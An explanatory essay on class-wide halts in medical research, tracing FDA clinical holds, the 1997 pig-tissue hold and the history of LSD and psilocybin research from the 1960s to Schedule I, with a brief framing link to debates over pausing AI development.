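# When halts on medical research outlast their reasons: psychedelics, xenotransplantation and the case of an AI pause

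## What is a class-wide halt, and when has it outlived its reason?

A class-wide halt stops human trials of every product of one kind. Regulators and companies also stop single trials when a drug looks dangerous or a study is poorly designed, but the rest of the field continues. If a class-wide halt continues after the reason for it has gone, patients lose the benefit of whatever the missing trials would have found. That loss is hard to see because those trials would have provided the evidence for it.

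Two episodes in American medicine look like examples. Psychedelics are drugs that alter perception and thought, such as LSD and psilocybin (the active compound in magic mushrooms). Human trials of them dwindled in the 1970s and took decades to return. In 1997 the US drug regulator stopped all trials of pig tissue in people over a pig virus, and surgeons began transplanting pig organs into living patients in any numbers only in the 2020s. The two cases interest people who argue about an AI pause, a deliberate stop to the training or release of the most capable AI systems, because critics fear that a temporary pause would become permanent. Supporters have as much reason to study the cases, because anyone who proposes a pause for a purpose needs a way to end it.

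### How a drug gets into human trials

In the United States, federal law forbids anyone to ship a drug across state lines before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it for sale. On its own, this rule would prevent most trials, since a company testing a drug usually has to send it to doctors in several states, so the law allows an exemption. The sponsor, which is the company, university or doctor behind a trial, requests the exemption by filing an investigational new drug application (IND). According to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, the file must contain the results of animal tests, a description of how the sponsor makes the drug, and a detailed plan, or protocol, for each proposed trial. The sponsor also promises to obtain informed consent from the participants and to submit the study to a local ethics committee for review.

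The sponsor then waits thirty days while FDA staff look for unreasonable risks. After that, the trial may begin by default unless the agency acts to stop it.

The FDA acts by issuing a clinical hold, an order that a trial may not start or continue. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds. For the earliest trials, they include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, and too little information to judge the risks. For later, larger trials, a design that cannot answer the research question is also grounds for a hold. During a hold, no new patient may receive the drug, and patients already taking it normally stop, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

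A hold has a condition for ending but no end date. The FDA must explain its reasons in writing within thirty days. Once the sponsor has corrected the deficiencies and sent a complete response, the FDA has another thirty days to answer. Congress set that second deadline in the Modernization Act of 1997, and the FDA amended its rules to match. The FDA must reply by then, but it can keep the hold in place. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), a trial may resume only after the sponsor has corrected the deficiencies or otherwise satisfied the agency, and the agency has told the sponsor that it may proceed. If every trial under an IND stays on hold for a year, the FDA may move the whole file to inactive status.

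A sponsor whose trials succeed files a new drug application (NDA) for permission to sell the drug. Every new drug has needed one since 1938, according to the FDA's *New Drug Application (NDA)*. Reviewers use it to decide whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and whether its label and manufacturing are adequate. On 9 November 2026, Compass Pathways completed an NDA for a synthetic psilocybin to treat depression that other treatments have failed to relieve. If the FDA approves it, it will be the first classic psychedelic to pass, according to *NDA Submission Complete* (Kuntz, 2026).

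Xenotransplantation means putting living animal cells, tissues or organs into a person. CDC's *U.S. Public Health Service Guideline on Infectious Disease Issues in Xenotransplantation* explains that these trials start with the same IND and face the same risk of a clinical hold, but the finished product needs a licence as a biological product instead of an NDA. Surgeons are still testing pig organs, and the record for a pig kidney in a living patient is 271 days, as Kuta (2026) reported in September in *A Genetically Modified Pig Kidney Kept a Man Alive*.

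### From one trial to a whole class

Under the regulation, a clinical hold is an order to one sponsor about the studies in that sponsor's file, and there is no procedure for holding a whole class of studies. The FDA in effect did so on 16 October 1997 by placing every trial of pig tissue on hold for the same reason.

A company on an ordinary hold fixes its own trial in response to the hold letter, while other companies continue to produce human data about the same kind of treatment. A class-wide halt stops every sponsor, however careful, so nobody produces those data.

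Someone also has to decide where the class ends, and any class-wide halt can include harmless things and miss dangerous ones. For example, in February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) put "fentanyl-related substances" under the strictest controls for two years. It defined them by chemical structure rather than by name, so the order covered thousands of compounds, many with unknown effects. Congress extended the temporary order several times and made it permanent in July 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) reports the complaint that the definition may cover inactive compounds and miss dangerous opioids with a different chemistry.

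### Four kinds of halt

Halts also differ in who imposes them and in what it takes to end them.

The heaviest kind of halt is a legal ban with an exemption for research. Schedule I, the strictest of the five schedules into which US law sorts controlled drugs, is for those that the government considers to have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. It includes LSD and psilocybin. Scientists may still work with these drugs, but only in federally approved studies. For decades, until July 2025, the DEA had to approve each research protocol, even one that the FDA had already reviewed under an IND. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025) describes the DEA's part as "often lengthy". For studies that have an IND or certain federal funding, the act replaced DEA approval with a notice to the DEA, and a researcher who already holds a registration can now start within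 thirty days. Congress or the DEA can move a drug out of Schedule I at any time, but neither has to consider doing so by a fixed date.

A regulator's hold is less severe, because the agency names a fault that the sponsor can fix. The 1997 hold worked the same way, even though it covered a whole class of trials. The FDA told sponsors what they had to develop before trials could resume.

A moratorium is a declared temporary halt, and it need not be binding. At a federal workshop in January 1998, some participants wanted a national moratorium on xenotransplant trials until a national advisory committee was operating. The FDA took a less formal step for organs from apes and monkeys, issuing guidance that such protocols "should not be submitted" until scientists knew enough about the infection risks. FDA guidance is not legally enforceable, but the agency added that it could place a clinical hold,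 which is binding, on any protocol that failed to deal adequately with those risks. *Revolutionizing medicine*, a review of liver xenotransplantation, says primate organs were prohibited in 1999. The guidance was not formally a prohibition, though its effect was close to that of one. When no rule forbids trials but nobody proposes or approves any, the field is under a de facto moratorium.

A company can withdraw a drug from research without any government action. *Therapeutic Potential of Psychedelic Compounds for Substance Use Disorders* recounts that the Swiss firm Sandoz distributed LSD widely to researchers and psychiatrists, under the name Delysid, from the late 1940s into the 1960s. Researchers who depend on one manufacturer lose their drug if the company withdraws it, whether for commercial reasons or out of embarrassment. The company does not have to explain its decision in writing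 or say what would lead it to resume supply.

Writers on these cases often use "moratorium" for several of these. *International Xenotransplantation Association (IXA) Position Paper* (Hawthorne, Pierson and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the measures of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The word is convenient, but it doesn't show who could end each halt and on what terms, which is most of what you need to know to guess how long a halt will last.

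### Trigger and rationale

The trigger of a halt is the event or finding that prompted it, and the rationale is the reason that would justify keeping it in force. At first the two are usually so similar that nobody distinguishes them, but they diverge later.

Porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs) are viruses whose genes are part of every pig's inherited DNA, so keeping herds clean and healthy does not remove them. The trigger in 1997 was laboratory evidence, which still stands, that PERVs could infect human cells. The rationale was that a transplant patient might catch the virus and pass it to others, and sponsors did not yet have adequate tests to detect it. Better tests and years of watching patients can answer that worry without changing the laboratory result. *Porcine Endogenous Retroviruses and Xenotransplantation, 2021* (Denner, 2021) reports that nobody had observed a transmission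 in trials that gave diabetic patients pig islet cells, the pancreatic cells that make insulin.

Even so, evidence about one product may not settle the question for the whole class. CDC's guideline cautioned that removing a patient's natural antibodies against pig tissue, or engineering pigs to escape rejection, might change how infectious the virus is. Results from islet cell transplants in diabetic patients are therefore weak evidence about the infection risk from an engineered pig's heart.

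A trigger can also fade while the rationale survives. A scandal over street use of a drug dies down after some years, but whether the drug is safe and works as a medicine is still an open question. The FDA would want it answered with or without a scandal.

### Three tests

Anyone who says that a halt has outlived its reason is claiming that its rationale has been answered, that the restriction still binds, and that trials are absent because of the restriction rather than because of weak results, lost funding or unsolved science.

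An FDA rule on vaccines against group A streptococcus, the bacterium behind strep throat and rheumatic fever, shows how the tests work. The agency issued the rule in 1979, aiming it at a set of old, poorly defined bacterial vaccines. Doctors had been trying to immunise people against the bacterium since the 1930s. Some early preparations caused severe reactions, and one study described rheumatic fever in three vaccinated children whose siblings had the disease. In December 2005 the FDA withdrew the rule as "both obsolete and a perceived impediment" to new vaccines (*Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus*, 2005).

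The reason for the halt clearly no longer applied. The old products were off the market, manufacturers could purify the bacterial components, and the FDA could catch a dangerous trial in its ordinary review.

It is unclear whether the rule still bound anybody. In the FDA's view, it had never covered purified vaccines. The expert panel behind it had taken care not to condemn these vaccines, which researchers were already testing in people at the time. Developers read the rule differently and complained about it in public meetings, including a workshop in March 2004. The rule therefore constrained people who misread it, possibly for a quarter of a century.

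There is too little evidence to settle the third test in this case. The FDA cited complaints but named no trial that the rule had stopped. Developers may have stayed away because of the regulation, or equally because of the rheumatic fever reports, which could worry an investor or an ethics committee even if there were no regulation.

A halt can make its own rationale difficult to challenge. Schedule I status rests partly on a drug having no accepted medical use, but the evidence for a medical use comes from trials, which Schedule I makes harder to run.

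Halts also bind to different degrees. Oregon and Colorado have authorised supervised psilocybin use under state law, but federal law still prohibits it outside research and a few narrow exceptions, as *Am I a candidate for magic mushrooms?* notes. Britain has its own Schedule 1, and *Illegal Drugs Laws*, an essay arguing that such controls make LSD research "almost impossible", estimates that a research licence there took about a year and cost around £5,000. That could sink a small university project. A drug company could easily cover the fee, though the delay might well be a problem. The essay adds that most hospitals are not allowed to hold the drug at all.

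The third test is the hardest because the rival explanations are good. Passie and van Elk (2026), in *Psychedelic therapy without durable effects*, reviewed 11 controlled studies from 1965 to 1977 and found that most showed no improvement lasting beyond a few weeks. They also cite a finding that the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, paid for no psychedelic clinical trials between 2006 and 2020. General drug law also played a part. After 1962 the sponsor of any drug had to prove that it worked, and *Regulation of human research with LSD in the United States (1949-1987)* (2017) finds that many LSD investigators fell short of the new standards. A study's failure to meet a rule covering all drugs is not the result of a class-wide halt. For pig transplants, unsolved scientific problems are an equally strong rival explanation. The first recorded pig heart transplant,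 in London in 1968, failed through immediate rejection, 29 years before the FDA's hold.

| Date | Field | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Psychedelics | LSD enters Schedule I | *Therapeutic Potential of Psychedelic Compounds for Substance Use Disorders* |
| 1977 | Psychedelics | Last of the 11 early controlled studies appears | Passie and van Elk |
| 1997 | Pig tissue | FDA puts all US trials on hold | CDC |
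| 1998 | Pig tissue | The hold ends | *Revolutionizing medicine* |
| 2004 | Psychedelics | Johns Hopkins University starts a psilocybin programme | Passie and van Elk |
| By May 2024 | Pig organs | Five transplants into living patients in the recent wave | Hawthorne and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Psychedelics | First complete psilocybin NDA | Kuntz |

The gap in trials does not match the dates of the restriction in either field. Controlled psychedelic studies kept appearing for seven years after LSD entered Schedule I, and new research began in the 2000s while the drugs were still in it. The hold on pig tissue ended more than two decades before pig organs reached living patients in any numbers. The restrictions may still have contributed to the gaps, because a ban can also deter researchers from applying for a licence, and records of rejected applications would not show this.

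## Who or what ended psychedelic research in the 1960s and 1970s?

Most short histories blame the government. *Therapeutic Potential of Psychedelic Compounds for Substance Use Disorders*, for example, says Schedule I "practically halted" the research after 1970. The British Psychological Society's *Looking Back* starts earlier, with an FDA clampdown after 1962, and calls the reasons mostly political. But Oram (2016), who went through the FDA's files for *Prohibited or regulated?*, argues that no law or agency ever prohibited LSD research and that federal officials worked to keep it going. If Oram is right, the field may have failed for reasons of its own, and the psychedelic case is weaker evidence about the danger of class-wide halts than people assume.

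LSD reached the United States in 1949, and psychiatrists soon used it in two ways. In psycholytic therapy, patients took low or medium doses over many sessions to loosen memories and defences during psychoanalysis. In psychedelic therapy, they took a single high dose after weeks of preparation, with the aim of producing an overwhelming, often mystical experience that would change how they lived. Humphry Osmond and Abram Hoffer developed psychedelic therapy in Canada in the 1950s, mainly for alcoholism. Their younger colleagues reported that half of their patients were abstinent six to twelve months later. In *The 21st Century Revival of Therapeutic Research on Classic Psychedelic Drugs*, Hall recounts the objections that the groups were tiny, that they had no comparison treatment, and that the therapists judged their own results.

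### New rules for every drug

Until 1963 a manufacturer could send an unapproved drug to any qualified researcher who signed a statement promising adequate facilities and personal supervision. Some companies used this rule to build a market. The William S. Merrell Company gave doctors thalidomide, a sedative, and recommended it for routine use while the FDA was still withholding approval. An estimated 16,000 patients took it before it became clear that taking it during pregnancy can cause severe limb deformities in the baby.

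Congress responded in October 1962 with the Drug Amendments. A company now had to prove that a drug worked, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations", before selling it. The FDA also gained oversight of human trials and created the IND for that purpose. The new rules took effect on 7 February 1963, and sponsors of drugs already in human trials had until 7 June to file an IND. Unlike today, a sponsor could start work on the day it filed, though the FDA could terminate the IND later if the filing was inadequate.

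Sandoz filed for LSD and psilocybin shortly before the deadline. The FDA's pharmacologists found too little toxicity data and recommended that the agency consider ending the trials. The FDA could have used this as a pretext to stop LSD research, but its Bureau of Medicine let the trials continue. The bureau cited a bibliography of more than 1,000 papers, which recorded no deaths or serious side effects, and asked Sandoz for more data.

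In 1963, Sandoz restricted its supply of LSD to hospital researchers funded by or working under the National Institute of Mental Health, a state agency or the Veterans Administration, which ran hospitals for former soldiers. This cut off doctors in private practice. The arrangement began with 17 LSD investigators and had about 70 by 1966. Sandoz's reason for the restriction is unclear, but it may have wanted to distance itself from people like the psychologists Timothy Leary and Richard Alpert, whom Harvard had dismissed earlier in 1963 after their psychedelic research drifted into heavy informal use.

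### A manufacturer's veto

Harold Abramson, a New York psychiatrist, had worked with LSD since 1951. Sandoz first listed him as an investigator and then removed him, because he did not meet its new criteria. He had applied for an NIMH grant, which might have brought him within them, but said the institute had turned him down because it did not believe his work on Siamese fighting fish. (He had reported that the fish swim nose up in water containing LSD.)

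The FDA told Abramson that anyone could sponsor a trial, so he set out to file his own IND. He already had a stock of LSD from Sandoz, but he lacked the information for the first six items on the form, which covered the drug's chemistry, its manufacturing controls, and the animal and other evidence that it was reasonably safe to give to people. Only the manufacturer could supply much of this. He asked Sandoz for it in November 1963, but the company refused, replying that it would remain "the sole sponsor of LSD-25 in the United States".

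Abramson pointed out that the FDA already had the data in Sandoz's own file. But the file was confidential, and the agency could not consult it for another applicant without Sandoz's written permission. FDA staff had therefore read the safety evidence and relied on it to let Sandoz's investigators proceed, but had to review Abramson's application as if they had never seen it. An FDA inspector who visited him in June 1964 told him that nobody doubted his qualifications and that "it was just a matter of law". In May 1965 the agency gave him ten days to supply the missing information. It terminated his IND on 23 July, and he never gave LSD to patients in a study again.

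The FDA might have turned Abramson down anyway. Frances Kelsey, the official who had held up thalidomide's approval, had heard that he was "rather an LSD enthusiast" and sent the inspector partly out of suspicion. But the agency never judged his proposal on its merits. Abramson thought Sandoz was punishing him for criticising another of its drugs. Oram finds little evidence of that and thinks the company simply applied its policy.

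The other independent applicant, the International Foundation for Advanced Study, would have struggled to get an IND for any drug. The Californian non-profit had given psychedelics to about 350 people, but it too lacked Sandoz's data, and three of its proposed investigators had no medical or psychological training. Two of the three, the foundation's founder Myron Stolaroff and a Stanford professor, were engineers. Its one distinguished psychiatrist, Charles Savage, left for a hospital in Maryland, and his replacement proposed to supervise the Californian clinic from New Jersey. The FDA's reviewers first recommended termination in October 1963, but the agency waited until February 1965, largely out of respect for Savage.

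Both refusals followed from a form that every drug's sponsor had to complete, so neither was aimed at LSD. The form suited large companies with laboratories. LSD was unusually vulnerable to the change because so many of the people working with it were independent enthusiasts, and it was also vulnerable to the decisions of one company.

### Sandoz pulls out

Congress passed its first law against LSD in July 1965. The Drug Abuse Control Amendments banned the manufacture, sale and distribution of hallucinogens, stimulants and depressants outside legitimate commerce and research, but left possession for personal use legal. The law did not directly affect researchers working under an investigational new drug (IND) exemption.

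By the time the Drug Abuse Control Amendments took effect in February 1966, Sandoz, whose patent on LSD had expired, was already preparing to stop supplying the drug. On 7 December 1965 its representatives met officials from the FDA and the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), which was funding about 20 LSD projects. Jonathan Cole, who ran NIMH's centre for psychiatric drug research, saw "some evidence of benefit" in alcoholism and in neuroses that had resisted other treatment, and wanted researchers to keep their supply. One proposal was for NIMH to find a new source of LSD and for each investigator to file an investigational new drug application. Another was for the FDA to approve LSD for sale under very restrictive labelling, but that required a new drug application, which Sandoz did not intend to submit. A third, still open when the meeting ended, was for some organisation, possibly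 Sandoz, to act as sponsor while NIMH covered the costs.

On 8 April 1966, Sandoz told the FDA that it was immediately withdrawing its sponsorship of LSD and psilocybin. It stopped distributing both drugs worldwide. (Hall dates this to 1965, when the company was still only planning it.) Its American medical director was convinced that none of Sandoz's LSD had reached the street, but said the company could no longer bear the responsibility given the publicity and the growing black market.

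About 70 investigators lost their sponsor. Officials from the FDA, NIMH and the Veterans Administration agreed with Sandoz that 12 of them could keep using the drug while they wrote their own INDs, because they used it daily in their work and an interruption would have wrecked that work. On 11 April Sandoz told the other investigators to return their stocks. It topped up the supplies of the 12 and delivered the rest to NIMH, which took over as distributor.

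The following month Senator Robert F. Kennedy held a hearing on LSD, where he asked the FDA commissioner, James Goddard, why research that had seemed worthwhile six months earlier had stopped. The figure given at the hearing was nine, the number of research programmes with approval in late May, whereas the earlier figure of twelve counted the investigators who escaped the recall in April. A programme can have more than one investigator. Projects were also finishing all the time, which Goddard said explained part of the fall from 70. Oram does not trace the difference between twelve and nine person by person, but it doesn't imply a second round of closures.

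Goddard also told Kennedy that every investigator needed an IND, that the others were welcome to file, and that the FDA's job was to assess proposals, not to look for them. He was correct, but this was not much help, because anyone filing alone would face the problem that had defeated Abramson unless Sandoz released its data.

Sandoz's withdrawal of the main psychedelics used in medical research was the closest thing to a class-wide halt between 1962 and 1976. It took effect almost immediately, but three federal agencies partly reversed it within days. Sandoz acted for commercial reasons and to protect its name. The new law may have added to the publicity the company wanted to escape, but it did not require Sandoz to do anything about research.

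### The 1970 Act and the end of federal money

In October 1968 Congress also made possession for personal use a crime. Two years later, the Controlled Substances Act put LSD, psilocybin and mescaline in Schedule I and, for the first time, added a step for researchers that most other drugs did not require.

The criteria for Schedule I included abuse potential, no accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision. Psychiatrists who had used LSD with patients for years could fairly have disputed the last of these. But Justice Department officials told Congress that they did not plan to deliberate over medical evidence. They would check a drug's official status with the health authorities, which meant checking for an approved new drug application (NDA). Sandoz lacked commercial interest in LSD and so had never applied for one, which helped put the drug in the strictest class.

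A researcher now had to register with the Attorney General as well as satisfy the FDA. The Attorney General passed each application to the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, who judged the applicant's qualifications and the merits of the study. If the Secretary recommended registration, the Attorney General had little formal power to object, and could refuse only an applicant who had falsified the form, had a felony conviction involving controlled drugs, or had lost his medical licence.

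The practical effect of this is harder to establish. In a 1972 survey that Oram cites, 81% of the *Behavior Today* readers who replied called government red tape a "large" obstacle to psychedelic research. The respondents already had an interest in the drugs, and they were giving opinions about obstacles, not reporting failed applications. "Red tape" could also mean the IND, which every new drug needed. But a researcher who looked at the forms and gave up would leave no trace in the FDA's files, so a survey is one of the few places where such people could appear.

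FDA officials answered that they received few applications, which they attributed to disillusionment with the drugs. But there would also have been few applications if researchers had lost patience with the paperwork. Marijuana gave the officials a better argument, because it was also in Schedule I and was widely studied. Scientists who had funding and wanted to go ahead could clearly get through registration.

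Federal funding for psychedelic research lasted until 1974, four years after the drugs were placed in Schedule I. That year, the National Institute of Mental Health stopped funding the research and reported that LSD had no therapeutic applications. Oram dates the last American study to 1976.

### What the controlled trials found

NIMH based its verdict on trials that the 1962 law had encouraged. Oram (2012) argues in *Efficacy and Enlightenment* that the difficulty of proving efficacy did as much to end LSD therapy as the controversy over street use did. The FDA preferred double-blind trials, in which neither the patient nor the researcher knows who received the drug, though it accepted that they were not always possible. In 1966 Goddard told Congress that no adequate and well-controlled study supported using LSD for any medical purpose.

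LSD was partly unlucky in its timing. Chlorpromazine, the first antipsychotic, won FDA approval in 1954 on uncontrolled studies, and no well-controlled trial showed that it worked until 1960. LSD therapy was essentially psychotherapy, which did not need FDA approval, but because it involved a drug it had to meet the standard for drugs.

Four trials that NIMH funded between 1963 and 1968 are central to Oram's argument. In two, the patients received no psychotherapy. Leo Hollister, in Palo Alto, gave 72 alcoholic patients either LSD or the stimulant dextroamphetamine in a comfortable room, told them as little as possible about the drugs, and offered brief reassurance when they needed it. Keith Ditman, in Los Angeles, compared LSD with a stimulant and a tranquilliser. He assessed how far each session had produced experiences that therapists considered helpful, such as self-understanding, and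 LSD did no better than the other two drugs. He did not measure long-term drinking.

Arnold Ludwig's trial in Wisconsin, the most elaborate, randomly assigned 176 men to LSD with psychotherapy, LSD with psychotherapy and hypnosis, LSD alone, or a few hours of solitary reflection without a drug. Social workers who did not know which treatment each man had received followed them for a year. All four groups improved by about the same amount. The American Psychiatric Association gave the study a prize. Savage, by then working in Maryland, complained that Ludwig had tested something other than psychedelic therapy. The preparation was a single two-hour interview, the therapists were newly trained in using LSD, and only 8.4% of the patients had a mystical experience. He called this "bias in, bias out". Ludwig's team replied that the patients who had such experiences fared no better than the rest.

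The Maryland group, under Albert Kurland, ran the fourth trial. It used the full method, with about 20 hours of psychotherapy beforehand and a therapist and nurse present throughout the session. One group took 450 micrograms of LSD and the other took 50. At six months the researchers rated 53% of the high-dose patients "essentially rehabilitated" in their drinking, against 33% of the low-dose patients, a statistically significant difference. By eighteen months the figures were 54% and 47%, and the difference was no longer significant. *Regulation of human research with LSD in the United States (1949-1987)* singles out Kurland as an investigator who largely complied with the new rules. Even so, random assignment had left the groups unequal. The high-dose patients were better educated, less often divorced, and had fewer previous admissions for alcoholism, although the groups started with similar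 ratings for abstinence.

The table lists the main trials with long follow-up that Passie and van Elk reviewed. The figures are theirs, except for Kurland's six-month result, which comes from Oram.

| Trial | Patients | Treatments compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart, 1966 | 30 with alcoholism | LSD; ephedrine; no drug | No difference at 6 months |
| Hollister, 1969 | 72 with alcoholism | LSD; dextroamphetamine | LSD better at 2 months, no difference at 6 |
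| Ludwig, 1969 | 176 with alcoholism | LSD in three forms; no drug | No difference up to 12 months |
| Johnson, 1969 | 95 with alcoholism | LSD with or without a therapist; a sedative and stimulant; usual care | No difference at 12 months |
| Bowen, 1970 | 44 with alcoholism | 500 or 25 micrograms of LSD | No difference at 12 months |
| Kurland, 1971 | 135 with alcoholism | 450 or 50 micrograms of LSD | High dose better at 6 months, no significant difference at 12 or 18 |
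| Savage, 1973 | 74 with heroin addiction | LSD during a residential stay; outpatient care | 25% abstinent at 12 months with LSD, 5% without |
| Savage, 1973 | 96 with neuroses, mostly depression and anxiety | 350 or 50 micrograms of LSD; usual care | No difference at 6, 12 or 18 months |
| Rhead, 1977 | 103 with alcoholism | DPT, a short-acting psychedelic; psychotherapy; usual care | No difference at 6 or 12 months |

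Only the heroin trial showed a clear advantage for LSD after a year, and the comparison was unfair because the LSD patients lived in a halfway house for several weeks and had twice as many hours with therapists as the outpatients. Passie and van Elk are a little harsh on Kurland. They report Kurland's results at the end of treatment and at 12 and 18 months, but not at six months, when the high-dose group was doing better.

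### Why blinding fails

Researchers use blinding so that they don't mistake a patient's hopes for an effect of the drug. Sugar pills don't keep an LSD trial blind, because patients who take them notice that nothing is happening. The trials therefore used active placebos, which are drugs that patients can feel but that aren't expected to help them. In Reginald Smart's Toronto trial, patients received either LSD or ephedrine, a stimulant. Guesses about which drug had been given were still right for 19 of the 20 sessions.

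A perfect active placebo may be impossible even in theory. If the experience itself heals the patient, a placebo that reproduced the experience would heal the patient too. Kurland used a low dose of LSD, which gives patients some of the same sensations as a high dose but may also help them a little, making the high dose look less effective than it is.

Critics asked Kurland's team to add another control group of patients who took LSD without the therapy. Rick Doblin, who wrote a Harvard dissertation on the regulation of psychedelics, pointed out that this would have been unethical in the researchers' own view, because they believed that preparing patients for the drug kept them safe.

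Failed blinding normally makes a drug look more effective, because patients who know they have received it expect to get better, and patients who know they haven't may be disappointed and do worse. The alcoholism trials that compared LSD with stimulants or usual care found no lasting benefit even with that advantage, so their results are stronger evidence against LSD as a treatment than they first appear.

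### Did the trials deserve their influence?

A 2012 meta-analysis pooled six randomised trials of LSD for alcoholism, with 536 patients, and found a benefit. In the five trials that classed patients as improved or not improved, 59% of the LSD patients had improved at the first follow-up, against 38% of the controls. These totals somewhat overstate LSD's advantage because they mix trials with different proportions of treated patients. When the analysis compared each trial's LSD patients with its controls, the average advantage was 16 percentage points, or one extra patient improved for every six treated. The benefit was still statistically significant at six months but not at twelve.

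Passie and van Elk reject this result. They object that the analysis reduced varied outcomes to "improved" or "not improved" on unclear criteria, combined different LSD treatments, and gave no results for its test of whether the trials were consistent with one another. The last objection is wrong, because the analysis does report that test, which found almost no inconsistency. The analysis also lists the ratings it counted as improvement. A more serious weakness is that it used each trial's first follow-up, which came after one month in one trial and after twelve in another. Early measurements make a fading effect look bigger. Passie and van Elk also cite a 2024 meta-analysis that used only the three most rigorous trials and found a benefit at the first follow-up but none at two to three months or at six months.

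Both sides can accept that a single dose of LSD probably helped some alcoholic patients for a while, and that nobody has shown that it helped them for a year. In the early 1970s, even the short-term benefit was hard to see, because most of the trials were too small to detect a moderate effect and no one had pooled their results. Advocates had promised a cure, and a funder reading the trials one at a time would have found one disappointing result after another.

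Oram's claim that weak results ended the research fits the dates well. The results of the large trials appeared between 1969 and 1971, and NIMH gave up on the research in 1974. His further claim, that the results were weak because researchers neglected the therapy to satisfy the new standards, is only half convincing. It is a fair criticism of Hollister, Ditman and Ludwig. But the Maryland group believed in the method and applied it with care, and its benefits still faded in alcoholic patients. In the group's trial for neuroses, which included about 20 hours of preparation, the high dose did no better than the low one. In a later grant application, the group called its "somewhat magical one-session model" inadequate and proposed a longer treatment with several drug sessions.

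### Novak, Doblin, Oram and Hall

The historian Steven Novak holds Congress responsible. In passages that Oram quotes, Novak writes that Congress kept tightening the rules after 1962 until LSD research "virtually ground to a halt", and that in 1966 it "cut off nearly all LSD research". Doblin and several other historians also hold that regulation ended legitimate research, intentionally or not. People who lost permission for their research remembered it the same way. Stolaroff recalled that the FDA stopped all LSD research in the country in 1965.

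These claims are inaccurate. Sandoz had about 70 investigators in the spring of 1966, and the company itself made the cut that followed. The history of amphetamines also suggests that scandal and drug laws alone are not a sufficient explanation. Amphetamines caused a similar outcry in the late 1960s, and the laws of 1965 and 1970 covered them too, yet doctors went on prescribing them. But amphetamines were already established medicines when the panic began, while LSD was still experimental and had only one manufacturer, which was reluctant.

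Novak is more persuasive about the period before street use of LSD became a scandal. He traces the first official crackdown to worries about careless LSD therapists in Southern California. Hall similarly describes Sidney Cohen, a Los Angeles psychiatrist who used LSD himself. In the late 1950s Cohen reported psychoses and suicide attempts among private therapists' patients, and asked for tighter controls because he feared such therapists would discredit a useful treatment. Some of the pressure for regulation therefore came from inside the field.

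Oram's evidence is also incomplete. FDA files record who applied and what the agency told them, so they are good evidence against a deliberate shutdown, but they contain much less about researchers who never applied. Oram allows that the 1970 Act may have had some effect. Passie and van Elk think the treatment failed on its merits, but they also say that the new requirements slowed clinical studies.

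Hall's *Why was early therapeutic research on psychedelic drugs abandoned?* concludes that several causes "acted in concert": the tighter drug rules, Sandoz's withdrawal, the disappointing trials, the 1970 ban, drug companies' lack of interest in paying for trials, and fear for reputations. Senior researchers reportedly advised younger ones to stay away from the drugs. Passie and van Elk describe a 1966 survey of 19 psychedelic researchers, which found that alarmist press coverage had made volunteers less willing to take part and staff more cautious.

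Several causes probably contributed, and their dates help show how much each mattered. The 1963 rules, together with Sandoz's policy, forced out independent doctors. Sandoz's departure then caused the only sudden collapse in research, four years before Schedule I existed. The few trials that remained were better designed, and their poor results led the field's main federal funder to stop supporting it. The effect of the 1970 Act is the hardest to assess because the Act arrived at the same time as those results. It may have discouraged researchers who would otherwise have tried again with a different method, but there is no good count of them.

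Maryland's state government funded psychedelic research at Kurland's centre until 1979, according to Hall. That is three years after the last study in Oram's chronology, so the funding may have outlasted the trials. Hall does not list Schedule I among the reasons the funding ended. A congressional inquiry had exposed LSD experiments by the Army and the CIA, some of them on bases in Maryland, and the public had become uneasy about the subject. The researchers had also fallen out, which prompted an outside review that recommended spending the money on schizophrenia instead.

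## Why did psychedelic trials take decades to come back?

Oram dates the last American psychedelic study of the first era to 1976. The next new study to give volunteers a classic psychedelic began in late 1990, and studies in patients did not resume until the 2000s. LSD and psilocybin stayed in Schedule I throughout, and the rules for researching them changed little until 2025. The law alone therefore cannot explain the gap, but it may have contributed by making studies so slow and expensive that only people with unusual patience or money would try them.

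### The loop in Schedule I

One of the criteria for Schedule I is that a drug has no "currently accepted medical use". Congress never defined those words, so the DEA had to. In practice the phrase came to mean that the FDA had approved the drug for sale.

Under that reading, a drug needs an approved new drug application (NDA) to leave Schedule I, and the FDA normally wants two large successful trials before it approves one. But Schedule I makes those trials harder to run. Every site needs a DEA registration and secure storage, and the manufacturer needs a production quota. Sponsors also have less reason to start, because even after FDA approval, a company cannot sell the drug until the DEA reschedules it. With few sponsors there are few trials, so nobody files an NDA, and the drug still has no accepted medical use.

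The DEA has moved a few products out of Schedule I but left cannabis itself there. In 1986 it moved Marinol, a capsule of synthetic THC (the main active compound in cannabis), to Schedule II after the FDA had approved it for nausea caused by chemotherapy. In 2018 it moved Epidiolex, a cannabis extract for severe childhood epilepsy, to Schedule V. In both cases a company had a product to sell.

The Controlled Substances Act has no review date. Anyone may petition the DEA to move a drug to another schedule, but the agency has no deadline for a final answer. A campaign group petitioned over marijuana in 1972, and the resulting litigation ended in 1994 with marijuana still in Schedule I. In 2015 Congress gave the DEA a 90-day deadline to reschedule a drug, but it applies only after the FDA has approved the drug and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has recommended a schedule.

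### The 1971 Convention

The United Nations Convention on Psychotropic Substances spread similar controls abroad. It has its own Schedule I, which includes LSD, psilocybin, mescaline and DMT. Countries must prohibit all use of these drugs except for "scientific and very limited medical purposes", by authorised people in institutions that the government runs or has specifically approved. The Convention has no review date either, and moving a drug to a lower schedule requires an assessment by the World Health Organization and a two-thirds vote of the UN's drug commission.

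Governments signed the UN Convention on Psychotropic Substances in 1971, but it took effect in August 1976 and bound only the countries that had joined. The United States joined in 1980 and Britain in 1986. Petranker, Anderson and Farb (2020), in *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency*, date the "global prohibition" of psychedelics to 1971, which is therefore too early. American research had already stopped by the time the United States joined, so the Convention can't have ended it, though it did make a return more awkward.

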